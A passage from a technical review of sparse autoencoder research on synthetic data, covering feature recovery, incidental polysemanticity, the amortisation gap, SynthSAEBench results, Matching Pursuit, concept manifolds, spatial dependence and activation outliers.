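The ReLU SAE's average best match was 0.205, little better than the 0.15 or so expected from 16,000 random directions.

Anchoring helped a little, but lowering k in the TopK SAE helped far more. Without anchors, recovery was 86.7 per cent at k = 128, 93.9 per cent at k = 64 and 100 per cent at k = 32. Even 32 is about three times the number of features present. These results fit the earlier explanation that mixing occurs at high L0 because a looser limit on firing lets more wrong dictionaries reconstruct the data well.

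Another of these tests suggests that rarer features are not always easier to recover. The TopK SAE appears to have recovered 98.8 per cent of the features when about 100 were present and 82.2 per cent when about five were, probably because k suited the denser data better. This assumes that the test's sparsity labels are reversed and give the probability that a feature is present, which seems likely because the results listed for a sparsity of 0.01 repeat the main results, where each feature was present with probability 0.01.

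Tang and colleagues report that anchoring let a ReLU SAE recover all 800 features, but they give an average best match of only 0.436 for the same run. These figures cannot both be right, so the result is best ignored.

### Features that share a unit by accident

Random initialisation can also make a network polysemantic even when it has enough units to give every feature its own. This is called incidental polysemanticity.

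The standard example is a small autoencoder like the 2022 toy model, but with at least as many hidden units as features and an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Each input contains one feature. At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every hidden unit. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all of them by the same amount. The largest weights therefore grow and the others shrink, until each feature has weight on only one unit.

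Two features may happen to start with their largest weights on the same unit. With m units, the chance of this is 1/m for any given pair. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n features, so the expected number of such collisions is

n(n − 1)/(2m).

In about half of these pairs, the two weights have the same sign. Each feature then produces a false output for the other, and training removes one of them from the unit. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, so the unit is positive for one feature and negative for the other. The false outputs are negative and the output ReLU removes them, so training doesn't separate the two features. This leaves about n²/(4m) polysemantic units.

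For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 polysemantic units in a layer of 256 units and about four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths agreed well with it. A few spare units are therefore not enough to solve the problem. The network would need more than 16,000 units for the expected number of polysemantic units to fall below one.

The result depends on features never occurring together. Features stored with opposite signs cancel when both are present, so training would tend to separate them. The effect should therefore weaken as features occur together more often.

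It also does not carry over directly to SAEs, because a latent cannot have a negative activation, so it cannot represent two features with opposite signs. The count of features that start on the same unit still applies to an SAE with random initial weights, but the features that share a latent this way have weights of the same sign. Training can normally separate them if another live latent is free to represent one of them.

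### What one encoder pass cannot compute

An SAE's encoder applies the same simple learned formula to every input, which is called amortisation. Searching for the best sparse code for each input separately is slower but more accurate, and the difference in accuracy is the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that this gap cannot be zero when there are more features than dimensions.

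The three features in a plane show why. Suppose at most two are present at a time, so that every activation has exactly one correct code. When features 1 and 2 are present, latent 1 should report the strength of feature 1, whatever the strength of feature 2. Its encoder direction must therefore be perpendicular to d₂ and, by the same argument, to d₃. But d₂ and d₃ are not parallel, so a direction perpendicular to both is perpendicular to the whole plane, including d₁, and the latent cannot respond to feature 1.

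The general proof extends this to N features in M dimensions, with M smaller than N, where any two features may occur together. For exact recovery, each latent must have zero response to every feature but its own. A table of these responses, with a row for each latent and a column for each feature, would then be non-zero only on its diagonal and have rank N. But the features reach the encoder through only M dimensions, so the rank cannot exceed M. The ReLU does not help, because a latent that fires passes its value on unchanged. O'Neill and colleagues write the proof for ReLU, but the same argument works for TopK and JumpReLU, which also either pass a value on unchanged or set it to zero.

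The theorem assumes the compression preserves enough information for a slower method to recover the codes, so the encoder is at fault. The theorem does not give the size of the error. In a space with many dimensions, most feature directions overlap only slightly, so an encoder could get every feature's strength nearly right.

This is why the theorem is compatible with proofs that a one-layer autoencoder finds the right features. O'Neill and colleagues discuss such results by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019). Those proofs assume that the weights start close to the true dictionary and that the codes are random. Success is required only with high probability, and the recovered strengths can be approximate. Cui and colleagues' definition of full recovery is closer to O'Neill and colleagues' standard, because it requires exact strengths on every input. An encoder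 that fails that standard may still identify which features are present, as in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' result for on/off features.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features present in each input. They first trained two encoders directly on the correct codes, so the dictionary played no part. One was the SAE's encoder, and the other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has an extra hidden layer. They scored each encoder by the MCC between its predicted strengths and the true ones. With 1,024 hidden units, the MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder, and the difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When they instead fixed the decoder to the true dictionary and trained on reconstruction, the MLP again scored higher than the SAE's encoder, but searching for the codes separately for each input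 scored highest.

The result changed when each method had to learn its own dictionary. The SAE and the MLP scored about the same on the codes, and replacing the SAE's encoder with a search for the codes after training gave no clear improvement. Sparse coding, which searches for the codes during training as well as afterwards, scored more than 10 per cent higher. The SAE's dictionary was also about 10 per cent worse than those of the MLP and sparse coding. So the encoder was clearly at fault when the dictionary was right, but replacing it after training did not make up for a wrong dictionary.

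The size of these gaps is less certain. As O'Neill and colleagues describe the data, about half of the strengths are negative, which puts ReLU latents at the same disadvantage as in Song and colleagues' test. Even a latent that matched every positive strength exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with its feature. The MLP has the same limitation, so its comparison with the SAE is fair. Sparse coding doesn't have this limitation, at least as they write it, which could account for some of its lead.

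### Replacing the encoder with a solver

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, avoid this problem by drawing strengths between 0 and 1. They use a solver called FISTA, which finds the code f that minimises

½‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁

for each input x. Starting from a code of zeros, it compares the input with the current reconstruction, changes all the activations to reduce the difference, moves each one slightly towards zero, and repeats. An extra term based on the previous change speeds this up.

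In the earlier example with strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the encoder's code of 0.3, 0 and 0 leaves part of the activation unexplained. That remainder has a positive inner product with d₂, so the solver would turn on latent 2 in its next step, whereas an SAE's encoder stops after one step.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used this solver with three kinds of dictionary: the true one, one taken unchanged from a trained SAE, and one learned by alternating between solving for the codes and updating the directions. With the true dictionary, the solver recovered the codes almost perfectly at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. With an SAE's dictionary, it usually did little better than the SAE's own encoder. Both had an MCC of about 0.15 to 0.4, compared with about 0.75 to 0.95 for the alternating method. They conclude that the main problem is the dictionary rather than the encoder.

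That conclusion fits some of their SAEs much better than others. The table shows how the MCC changes when the solver replaces the encoder, and then when the true dictionary also replaces the learned one.

| SAE | Own encoder | Solver with the SAE's dictionary | Solver with the true dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU, 5,000 features | about 0.25 | about 0.4 | about 0.95 |
| TopK, 100 features | 0.35 to 0.45 | about 0.87 | at least 0.95 |

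In the first row, most of the improvement comes from the true dictionary. In the second, most of it comes from the solver. The TopK dictionary was already good, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true directions, but only about half of the latents that fired were the right ones. (The figures for the TopK SAE come from different tests. The 0.87 is for combinations of features that were absent from the training data, which should make it harder to reach.)

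It is unclear how far the TopK result extends to larger problems. The text reports that the TopK dictionary loses its advantage at scale, but a figure caption gives its cosine similarity as above 0.9 at every size.

The ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries may be poor because of how Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained the SAEs. The penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, and about 90 per cent of the latents fired when ten of the 100 features were present, so we would expect latents to mix features. Conjecture's L1 SAEs recovered their features when the penalty was in a suitable range. The failure here is therefore stronger evidence about the chosen loss than about SAEs in general.

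Too little data probably contributed to the failures with large numbers of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained on 5,000 inputs with ten features each, so with 5,000 features, each one appeared about ten times. The alternating method also failed in this setting, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 to the true directions. They varied the amount of data only with 100 features, where the alternating method's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 inputs to 0.98 with 1,000. The TopK and ReLU SAEs stayed at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, so a lack of data cannot explain their failure with 100 features.

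A more powerful encoder cannot always replace a solver. In a small test with three features in two dimensions, the training data paired feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. An encoder with an extra hidden layer was almost perfect on the training pairs, but when features 1 and 3 occurred together, it produced codes that belonged to the training pairs. A solver with a good dictionary avoids this problem because it computes each code from only the input and the dictionary.

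Replacing the encoder after training also underestimates how much the encoder is at fault. An SAE's decoder learns from the codes that its encoder computes, so if the encoder activates the wrong latents, the decoder can learn the wrong directions, and a solver added later still has to use them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how far off these directions were by using the dictionary of a TopK SAE as the starting point for the alternating method, again with 100 features. The MCC rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of updates, while a random dictionary started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level. This suggests that the SAE's directions were already close to the true ones and that learning from better codes improved them.

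## Do the results hold with thousands of features?

The experiments that isolated absorption, hedging and a wrong L0 used at most 50 features, and most had only one kind of relation between features. An SAE for a language model probably has all of these problems at once, on a much larger scale. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to combine them in one standard data set for comparing SAE designs.

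### The data and the SAEs

The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature averages about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is roughly the overlap of a billion random directions in 2,000 dimensions. The firing probabilities follow a power law from 0.4 down to 0.0005, and each input contains 34 features on average.

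Most of the features, 10,880 of them, belong to 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. Only one child of a parent can be present at a time, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's. The other 5,504 features have no parents or children. The generator also adds weak random correlations.

The SAEs had 4,096 latents and trained on 200 million samples, which took 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs at each value. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, an automatic controller adjusted the penalty during training until the L0 reached its target.

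### Which design did best?

Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents and Matching Pursuit SAEs the best reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs came between them on both measures. The F1 of the Matryoshka SAEs peaked at about 0.88, when L0 was between 25 and 30. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had almost identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25. L1 SAEs did poorly on every measure in a variant with deeper trees.

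The benchmark may suit Matryoshka SAEs unusually well. The generator places more frequent features higher in the trees. The 4,096 most frequent features all belong to trees, and the 128 most frequent are the roots. The first level of the Matryoshka SAEs also had 128 latents. The variant with deeper trees kept the 128 roots, so it did not test whether this match matters.

Matryoshka SAEs had no such advantage on Korznikov and colleagues' data, which has no hierarchy. When the frequencies of the 3,200 features varied widely, a TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of them, while Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. So the ranking of SAE designs depends on the data, even when every feature is a fixed direction.

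### The gap between SAEs and probes

To find out how well any simple detector could do, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. A probe is a small classifier trained on examples labelled with whether the feature is present. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE.

Each probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compares it with a threshold. A JumpReLU latent fires by the same kind of rule, so the form of the encoder does not explain the gap between the probes and the SAEs. (The amortisation gap concerns features' exact strengths, which are harder to compute than whether a feature is present.) The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they had labels and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1. The SAE average also covers every latent, including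 any whose closest match is a rare feature.

Changing the L0 did not close the gap, because raising it increased recall but lowered precision. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each of 4,096 features, and an average input contains 25 of them. With an L0 of 15, at least ten of those 25 have no active latent, so overall recall cannot exceed 60 per cent. With an L0 of 45, at least 20 latents fire for absent features, so overall precision cannot exceed about 56 per cent. With an L0 of 25, both could be perfect, but only if every latent fired on exactly the right inputs.

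### How Matching Pursuit works

A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder weights. It starts with a remainder r equal to the activation and repeats two steps:

1. Find the latent j whose decoder direction wⱼ has the largest inner product with r.
2. Activate it by that amount and subtract its contribution, so that r becomes r − (wⱼ·r)wⱼ.

After k rounds, the squared length of r is the reconstruction error. If the decoder directions have length one, each round reduces this error by (wⱼ·r)², whether or not the latent's feature is present.

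Costa, Fel and colleagues introduced Matching Pursuit SAEs in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) to represent hierarchies better. After each round, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction of the latent just used, so an SAE could capture a parent feature first and then a child in what remains. They tested the design on a synthetic tree in which directions at different levels were perpendicular but directions at the same level could overlap. Of the designs they compared, only Matching Pursuit preserved both patterns in its dictionary. The comparison measured the angles between directions but not whether latents fire at the right times.

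The method can reconstruct an activation with the wrong features. For example, suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1). Feature 1 is present at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.5, so the activation is (1.3, 0.4). Two SAEs each have the true dictionary and may use two latents.

| Method | Active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
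| Correct code | Latent 1 at 1.0, latent 2 at 0.5 | 0 |
| Tied TopK SAE without biases | Latent 1 at 1.3, latent 2 at 1.1 | 0.67 |
| Matching Pursuit | Latent 1 at 1.3, latent 3 at 0.4 | 0 |

The TopK SAE activates the right latents but counts the overlap between their directions twice, so it reconstructs the activation badly. Matching Pursuit first uses latent 1 at 1.3, which leaves (0, 0.4). This remainder fits latent 3 better than latent 2, so the method activates latent 3, whose feature is absent, and reconstructs the activation with zero error. Because there is no error to reduce, training on this input does not correct the mistake.

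Matching Pursuit does not necessarily prevent absorption either, even though it uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. In the dog-and-animal example, suppose the dog latent points midway between the two features. When both features are present, the dog latent's inner product with the activation is 1.41, compared with 1 for the animal latent. Matching Pursuit therefore selects the dog latent first and subtracts its contribution, which leaves nothing to activate the animal latent. When only the animal feature is present, the animal latent has the larger inner product and fires correctly. An ordinary encoder needs a negative weight to keep the animal latent off when both features are present, but in Matching Pursuit the subtraction has the same effect.

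Chanin's *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025) found that matching pursuit SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2b had more absorption, better reconstruction and worse probing scores than other designs. They were also much slower to train, because each round needs as much computation as a full encoder pass in an ordinary SAE.

### Changing the overlap alone

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features, their frequencies and their relations the same. The formula for random directions implies that a feature's largest absolute cosine with another averages about 0.25 in 256 dimensions and 0.11 in 1,536. All the SAEs had an L0 of 25. Because smaller spaces mean smaller SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used fewer training samples, roughly half the usual 200 million at 256 dimensions.

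As the overlap increased, four of the designs explained less of the variance in the activations. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, but their F1 and MCC scores fell. This is the clearest evidence that they reconstruct activations well partly because of the overlap. If they had been finding the right features, more overlap should have made reconstruction harder, as it did for the other designs.

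If 4,096 latents and an activation all point in random directions, a rough calculation suggests that 25 rounds of Matching Pursuit would account for more than half of the activation's squared length in 256 dimensions, but only about an eighth in 1,536. When there are many latents in few dimensions, some latent always resembles the remainder, the part of the activation not yet accounted for, by chance. An encoder that selects all its latents at once cannot exploit these chance matches as easily, because it does not compute the remainder.

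Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting, although the SAEs were not memorising a limited set of inputs. They suggest it may explain why simple encoders are so hard to beat, even though O'Neill and colleagues proved that such encoders cannot compute exact codes. The sweep supports this explanation for Matching Pursuit, the only multi-step encoder it included.

### Changing the correlations and strengths

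Stronger correlations again improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, but these effects were much smaller than those of changing the overlap. Matryoshka SAEs were the only ones whose reconstruction did not improve, apparently because of dead latents. The effect on MCC was mixed. Changing the number of shared random factors behind the correlations from 1 to 100 made almost no difference.

These small effects are weak evidence about strongly correlated features. According to the generator's formula, the Gaussian values of two features in the benchmark typically have a correlation of only about 0.05 in magnitude. The generator also shrinks all the correlations if the correlation setting is too high to be mathematically possible, which would keep the typical magnitude below about 0.1 throughout the test. The five-feature experiment that showed clear mixing used correlations of 0.4. The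 benchmark's trees make features much more dependent on each other than the correlation setting does.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of the features' strengths from 0.5 to 10, MCC rose and F1 fell in every SAE design. Very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to find, but weak firings are hard to distinguish from overlap with other features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain why L1 SAEs had the best MCC at high standard deviations.

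Part of the drop in F1 may come from the generator. The average strength is between 4 and 5, so with a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the draws are negative, and the generator sets them to zero. This leaves fewer features present on each input, but the SAEs still had an L0 of 25, so some of the extra false firings would occur even if weak features were no harder to detect.

### Is the dictionary too narrow to succeed?

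An SAE with 4,096 latents cannot have one for each of the benchmark's 16,384 features, so one could object that failure is inevitable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models also always have fewer latents than there are true features. Squared error rewards hedging when there are too few latents, which the two researchers consider a problem for better designs to solve, not a flaw in the test.

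The objection is also weaker than it looks, because neither score requires the SAE to find every feature. F1 averages over latents and MCC averages over 4,096 matched pairs, so an SAE with the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most frequent features would score 1 on both.

Whether training can reach such an SAE is a separate question. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin had Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, try to improve the benchmark scores with little human guidance. Claude raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84 without adding latents, so the narrow dictionary was not what had kept F1 at 0.88. A commenter on the post reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which switches off latents that contribute too little to the reconstruction.

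Width matters more for MCC. When Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature strengths, its MCC was only about 0.87. Minimising squared error produced imperfect directions even with perfect codes, as the hedging experiments would predict. The original MCC was 0.78, so this suggests that combining a narrow dictionary with squared error caused more than half of the shortfall from 1, and other factors caused the rest.

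One of Claude's changes added a small correction after the encoder pass, weighted by 0.3 and similar to one step of the FISTA solver. A single correction worked best. Too many corrections improved reconstruction but made the latents track the true features less well, much as Matching Pursuit did. So a more powerful encoder can help, as long as it doesn't optimize reconstruction too far.

Chanin suspects that many of these gains are specific to the benchmark, since Claude tried many ideas on the same synthetic data. Early results on language models were mixed, and the 0.3 correction appeared to fail there.

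### Testing the scores used for language models

In May 2026, Chanin used SynthSAEBench to check scores from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for language-model SAEs. Those tests cannot compare latents with true features, so it was unclear whether a higher score meant a better SAE. Chanin recreated three of them on the synthetic data:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a feature.
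- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for detecting one feature and checks that related features are less affected.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on two features that always occur together, then tries to remove its reliance on the unwanted one by removing latents.

The table shows how closely each score's ranking of 35 SAEs matched their ranking by MCC. A value of 1 means the same ranking, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse ranking. All the tasks used features among the 4,096 most frequent.

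| Score | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 and 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 and 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 and 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing was the most reliable metric, but it barely distinguished good SAEs from mediocre ones. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy on almost every SAE, although the SAEs' MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing results also tracked F1 less closely than they tracked MCC, because a classifier can set its own threshold for each latent and so ignore weak false firings that would lower F1.

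TPP had no relation to MCC at its usual setting of ten latents. SCR looks acceptable at that setting, but it ranked an SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, SCR tended to rank better SAEs lower. This may be because a clean SAE needs only one latent for each feature, so removing 500 mostly removes latents for unrelated features.

The 35 SAEs came from only five designs at seven L0 values, so these correlations could change with a different selection. SCR's correlation with MCC changed when Chanin trained five new SAEs on each of several variants of the data. At SCR's usual setting, it was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features were more frequent. Five SAEs are too few for precise figures, but SCR and TPP also failed a separate test on Gemma-2-2b, where their scores with 500 latents fell as training continued. Chanin recommends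 using neither. The most reliable score in the wider audit was a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of five, though even this did not reliably distinguish SAEs of the same design.

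## Which assumptions of the toy data shape the results?

In most of the synthetic data described so far, each feature is a fixed direction whose strength is never negative, the directions are random or perpendicular, and the experimenter draws each input separately. The activations are usually centered near zero, and the SAE often has exactly as many latents as features. Tang and colleagues, for example, list non-negativity, sparsity and independence as properties that their generator guarantees. Results from such data may not hold for a network whose activations lack these properties.

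### Features that curve

Some concepts take more than one direction to represent. Language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, for example, and a position on a circle takes two coordinates. Researchers call such a smooth, low-dimensional shape a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) built data from 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, using six variants of each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments). Each input was the sum of one point from each of four randomly selected manifolds. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and k from 3 to 25.

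Let K be the number of dimensions a manifold spans, which is 2 for a circle, 3 for a sphere and 4 for their version of a torus. An SAE captures the manifold if there is a fixed group S of at most K latents such that, for every point x on the manifold,

‖x − Σᵢ∈S fᵢwᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

where fᵢ is a latent's activation, wᵢ is its decoder direction and ε is a small allowed error. No latent has to point in any particular direction, as long as the group spans the right space. To score an SAE, Bhalla and colleagues picked the K decoder directions that best fitted each manifold, ignored all the other latents and measured how much of the manifold's variance remained in the reconstruction.

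This score peaked near k = 4. At lower k, latents responded to several unrelated manifolds. At higher k, many redundant latents fired at every point and no small group accounted for the manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. The evidence that the score declines at lower k is weak, because k = 3 was the only value tested below the peak.

Even at the peak, where k = 4, the latents can't fully capture the manifolds. Each input contains four manifolds, which span 2.6 dimensions on average, so a full reconstruction takes about ten active latents. With k = 4, there is only one per manifold. A second measure, based on which latents fire together, gave the clearest groups at k between about 8 and 16, which fits the estimate of ten better.

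The definition is also very strict for an ordinary SAE, whose latents cannot have negative activations. Bhalla and colleagues centred every manifold on zero, so two perpendicular latents can reconstruct only a quarter of a circle exactly and explain at most half of its variance. Three latents 120 degrees apart can reconstruct the whole circle, but K is only 2 for a circle. Bhalla and colleagues prove that low reconstruction error implies capture under certain conditions, but their proof uses an idealised solver that allows negative activations. The proof also requires every pair of latents to have an absolute cosine below 1/(2K − 1), which is 0.33 for a circle and 0.14 for a torus. Among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, the most overlapping pair has a cosine of about 0.4, so the trained SAEs probably did not meet this condition.

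Crowding does not explain the failures. Together the 48 manifolds span 126 dimensions, so the space had just enough room for all of them.

### Is a tile polysemantic?

When an SAE has more latents than a manifold needs, each latent can cover a small region of it. A latent might fire only on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, for example. Such a latent responds to part of one feature, not to several unrelated ones, so it is closer to feature splitting and is not polysemantic in the usual sense. It can still mislead, because someone who examines it alone would see a detector for two days and miss the circle they belong to. The latents at low k that responded to unrelated manifolds were polysemantic. In synthetic data, one way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether a latent also fires when its manifold is absent.

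Tiling also undermines the usual scores. A circle has no single true direction, so a latent's cosine with the feature's direction means little. Neighbouring tiles point in similar directions, which would raise the average cosine between latents even if none of them mixed features. Two training runs can tile the same circle at different angles, so their latents may differ without either set being wrong. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability of SAEs.

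They therefore looked for groups of latents instead of judging each one separately. They fitted an Ising model, borrowed from physics, which assigns a coupling to each pair of latents. The coupling measures how strongly the two tend to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for how often each fires and for all the other latents. Latents that jointly span a manifold have positive couplings, while tiles that fire at different times have negative ones. On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds and reproduced their shapes.

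The sparsity penalty can explain why SAEs tile. Suppose n latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and the two nearest latents reconstruct each point. The average L1 is then

tan(π/n) / (π/n),

or 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. But when they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling and extra latents soon brought no benefit.

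They don't explain the difference, but the encoder is a likely cause. A latent with a threshold of 0.87 fires within 30 degrees of its direction at radius 1 and within 64 degrees at radius 2, but never fires at radius 0.5. Narrow tiles therefore work only at a fixed radius. The radius is the feature's strength, so data that keeps a curved feature's strength constant may exaggerate tiling. This may apply to the circles and spheres of Bhalla and colleagues, although they used TopK SAEs with no L1 penalty.

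Tiling also affects other features because it uses up latents. Michaud and colleagues modelled how an SAE allocates latents to features. In their model, the loss on a manifold with n latents falls as n^(−β), and the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, adding latents to common manifolds eventually reduces the loss more than using them for rare features. In one simulation with a single such manifold, the best allocation of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. The simulation did not involve training an SAE, and Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are in this regime.

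*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues more generally that each SAE design suits concepts with a particular geometry. One response is the block-sparse featurizer, which replaces single latents with blocks of several directions and applies its sparsity limit to whole blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested it on 64 straight and 64 curved features in 128 dimensions, with four features present on each input. The table shows the average share of a feature's variance that each method recovered.

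| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Best single SAE latent | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents in groups (two methods) | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| Best three-dimensional block | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Groups of latents are a fairer comparison than single latents, because one latent cannot reconstruct a three-dimensional shape. Correlation between features makes the groups less accurate, because the grouping methods rely on which latents fire together and can put two features that often occur together into one group.

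Many features split across two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features. A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent. Jerpelea and Ananthram also found single blocks that contained up to three unrelated straight features. A unit with more dimensions than its feature can therefore become polysemantic by also representing other features.

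### Inputs that depend on one another

Dependence between features within a single activation causes hedging and absorption. Korznikov and colleagues use data with independent features and expect that correlations would only make recovery harder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) is about dependence between neighbouring activations instead.

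A vision model divides an image into patches and produces an activation for each. An object usually covers several adjacent patches, so neighbouring activations tend to contain the same features. An SAE's loss is a sum of separate losses, one per patch, so it doesn't account for this pattern. Mencattini and colleagues prove that shuffling the patches, together with their codes, leaves the loss unchanged. Minimising this loss amounts to finding the most probable codes, assuming that each patch's code is independent of the others. They argue that the loss therefore doesn't favour a latent that covers a whole lawn over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

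Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each code into a smooth part, which it estimates from the neighbouring patches, and a local part for details such as edges. Its loss penalises differences between neighbouring smooth parts. They compared it with ordinary SAEs on synthetic 16 × 16 grids in which some features spread over regions and others stayed local, making 300 matched comparisons for each SAE design. With TopK and BatchTopK, Spatial-SAE had a higher MCC, a higher F1 and less polysemanticity in every comparison, but never reconstructed better. With ReLU, it did better on those three measures in 85 to 88 per cent of comparisons, but again never reconstructed better. With JumpReLU, it did better on each of the three measures in at least 96 per cent of comparisons and also reconstructed better every time.

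These figures show how consistent the advantage was, but not its size. Part of the advantage could come from splitting the code in two, so Mencattini and colleagues also trained the split model without the spatial penalty. Adding the penalty raised F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points. The data did not follow the exact statistical model behind Spatial-SAE, which makes the test fairer, but they did have the kind of spatial structure it is designed to detect.

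On activations from the vision model DINOv2, Spatial-SAE's latents matched labelled objects better. With TopK, the best latent for each class averaged 65.4 per cent of a trained probe's F1, up from 57.5 per cent. Reconstruction was worse, mostly in fine detail.

The evidence that information from neighbouring patches helps is good, but the claim that the independence assumption causes fragmentation is weaker. An ordinary SAE's loss neither rewards nor penalises coherent maps. If each patch's activation determines its features, an ordinary SAE with the right dictionary would produce a coherent map without information from the neighbours.

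Drawing inputs independently probably did not distort earlier synthetic results, because the shuffling proof shows that the best dictionary for an ordinary SAE depends on how often each activation occurs, not on which activations are next to each other. Independent sampling mainly removes information that a different design could have used to make the task easier. This is an inference, since Mencattini and colleagues did not compare the same SAE on dependent and independent inputs.

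### Activations far from zero

In some networks, a few dimensions have a large value on every input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, imitated this with 100 random feature directions in 50 dimensions, five of them present on each input. They added a constant to one dimension and measured its effect with the ratio

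γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where μ is the average activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. They varied γ from about 1 to 50. Without the constant it would be only about 0.2, because random directions largely cancel when averaged. Synthetic data of this kind are therefore close to centred even if nobody centres them.

Before training, the biases are zero and a latent with encoder direction w receives the input

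w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The first term is the same for every input. If it is negative and large enough, no input can make the latent fire. In a ReLU SAE, the expected share of latents that start dead is

Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and C is about 4.26 when testing on 100,000 inputs. In a TopK SAE with n latents, a latent must also rank among the top k, and the share is roughly Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) − C/γ). The table applies both formulas to SAEs with 100 latents, the default size in these experiments.

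| γ | Dead at the start, ReLU | Dead at the start, TopK with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 79% |
| 20 | 42% | 92% |
| 50 | 47% | 94% |

The death rates in the synthetic tests closely followed the ReLU formula, and the TopK formula became accurate once γ exceeded about 3.

Some of these latents recover during training. Those that were dead only because other latents ranked above them in the top k usually recovered within 200,000 steps at γ = 20, as the activations of the higher-ranked latents shrank. Latents with permanently negative inputs can recover only once the SAE's bias has learned the offset, which happens slowly. When γ was 30 or more, the bias had covered only 50 to 70 per cent of the distance to the offset after two million steps, and 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still dead.

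Subtracting the average activation, or centring, solved the problem. At γ = 40, almost no latents died and the MMCS with the true features was 0.97, compared with 0.38 without centring. A hundred random directions in 50 dimensions would score about 0.35, so the uncentred SAE had learned almost nothing about the features. Experimenters can centre real activations just as easily, by starting the bias at the average. Across 454 layers of real models, Simon and colleagues found that γ predicted the initial death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89. The problem was worst in protein and vision models, while Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried.

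### Choices that experimenters rarely vary

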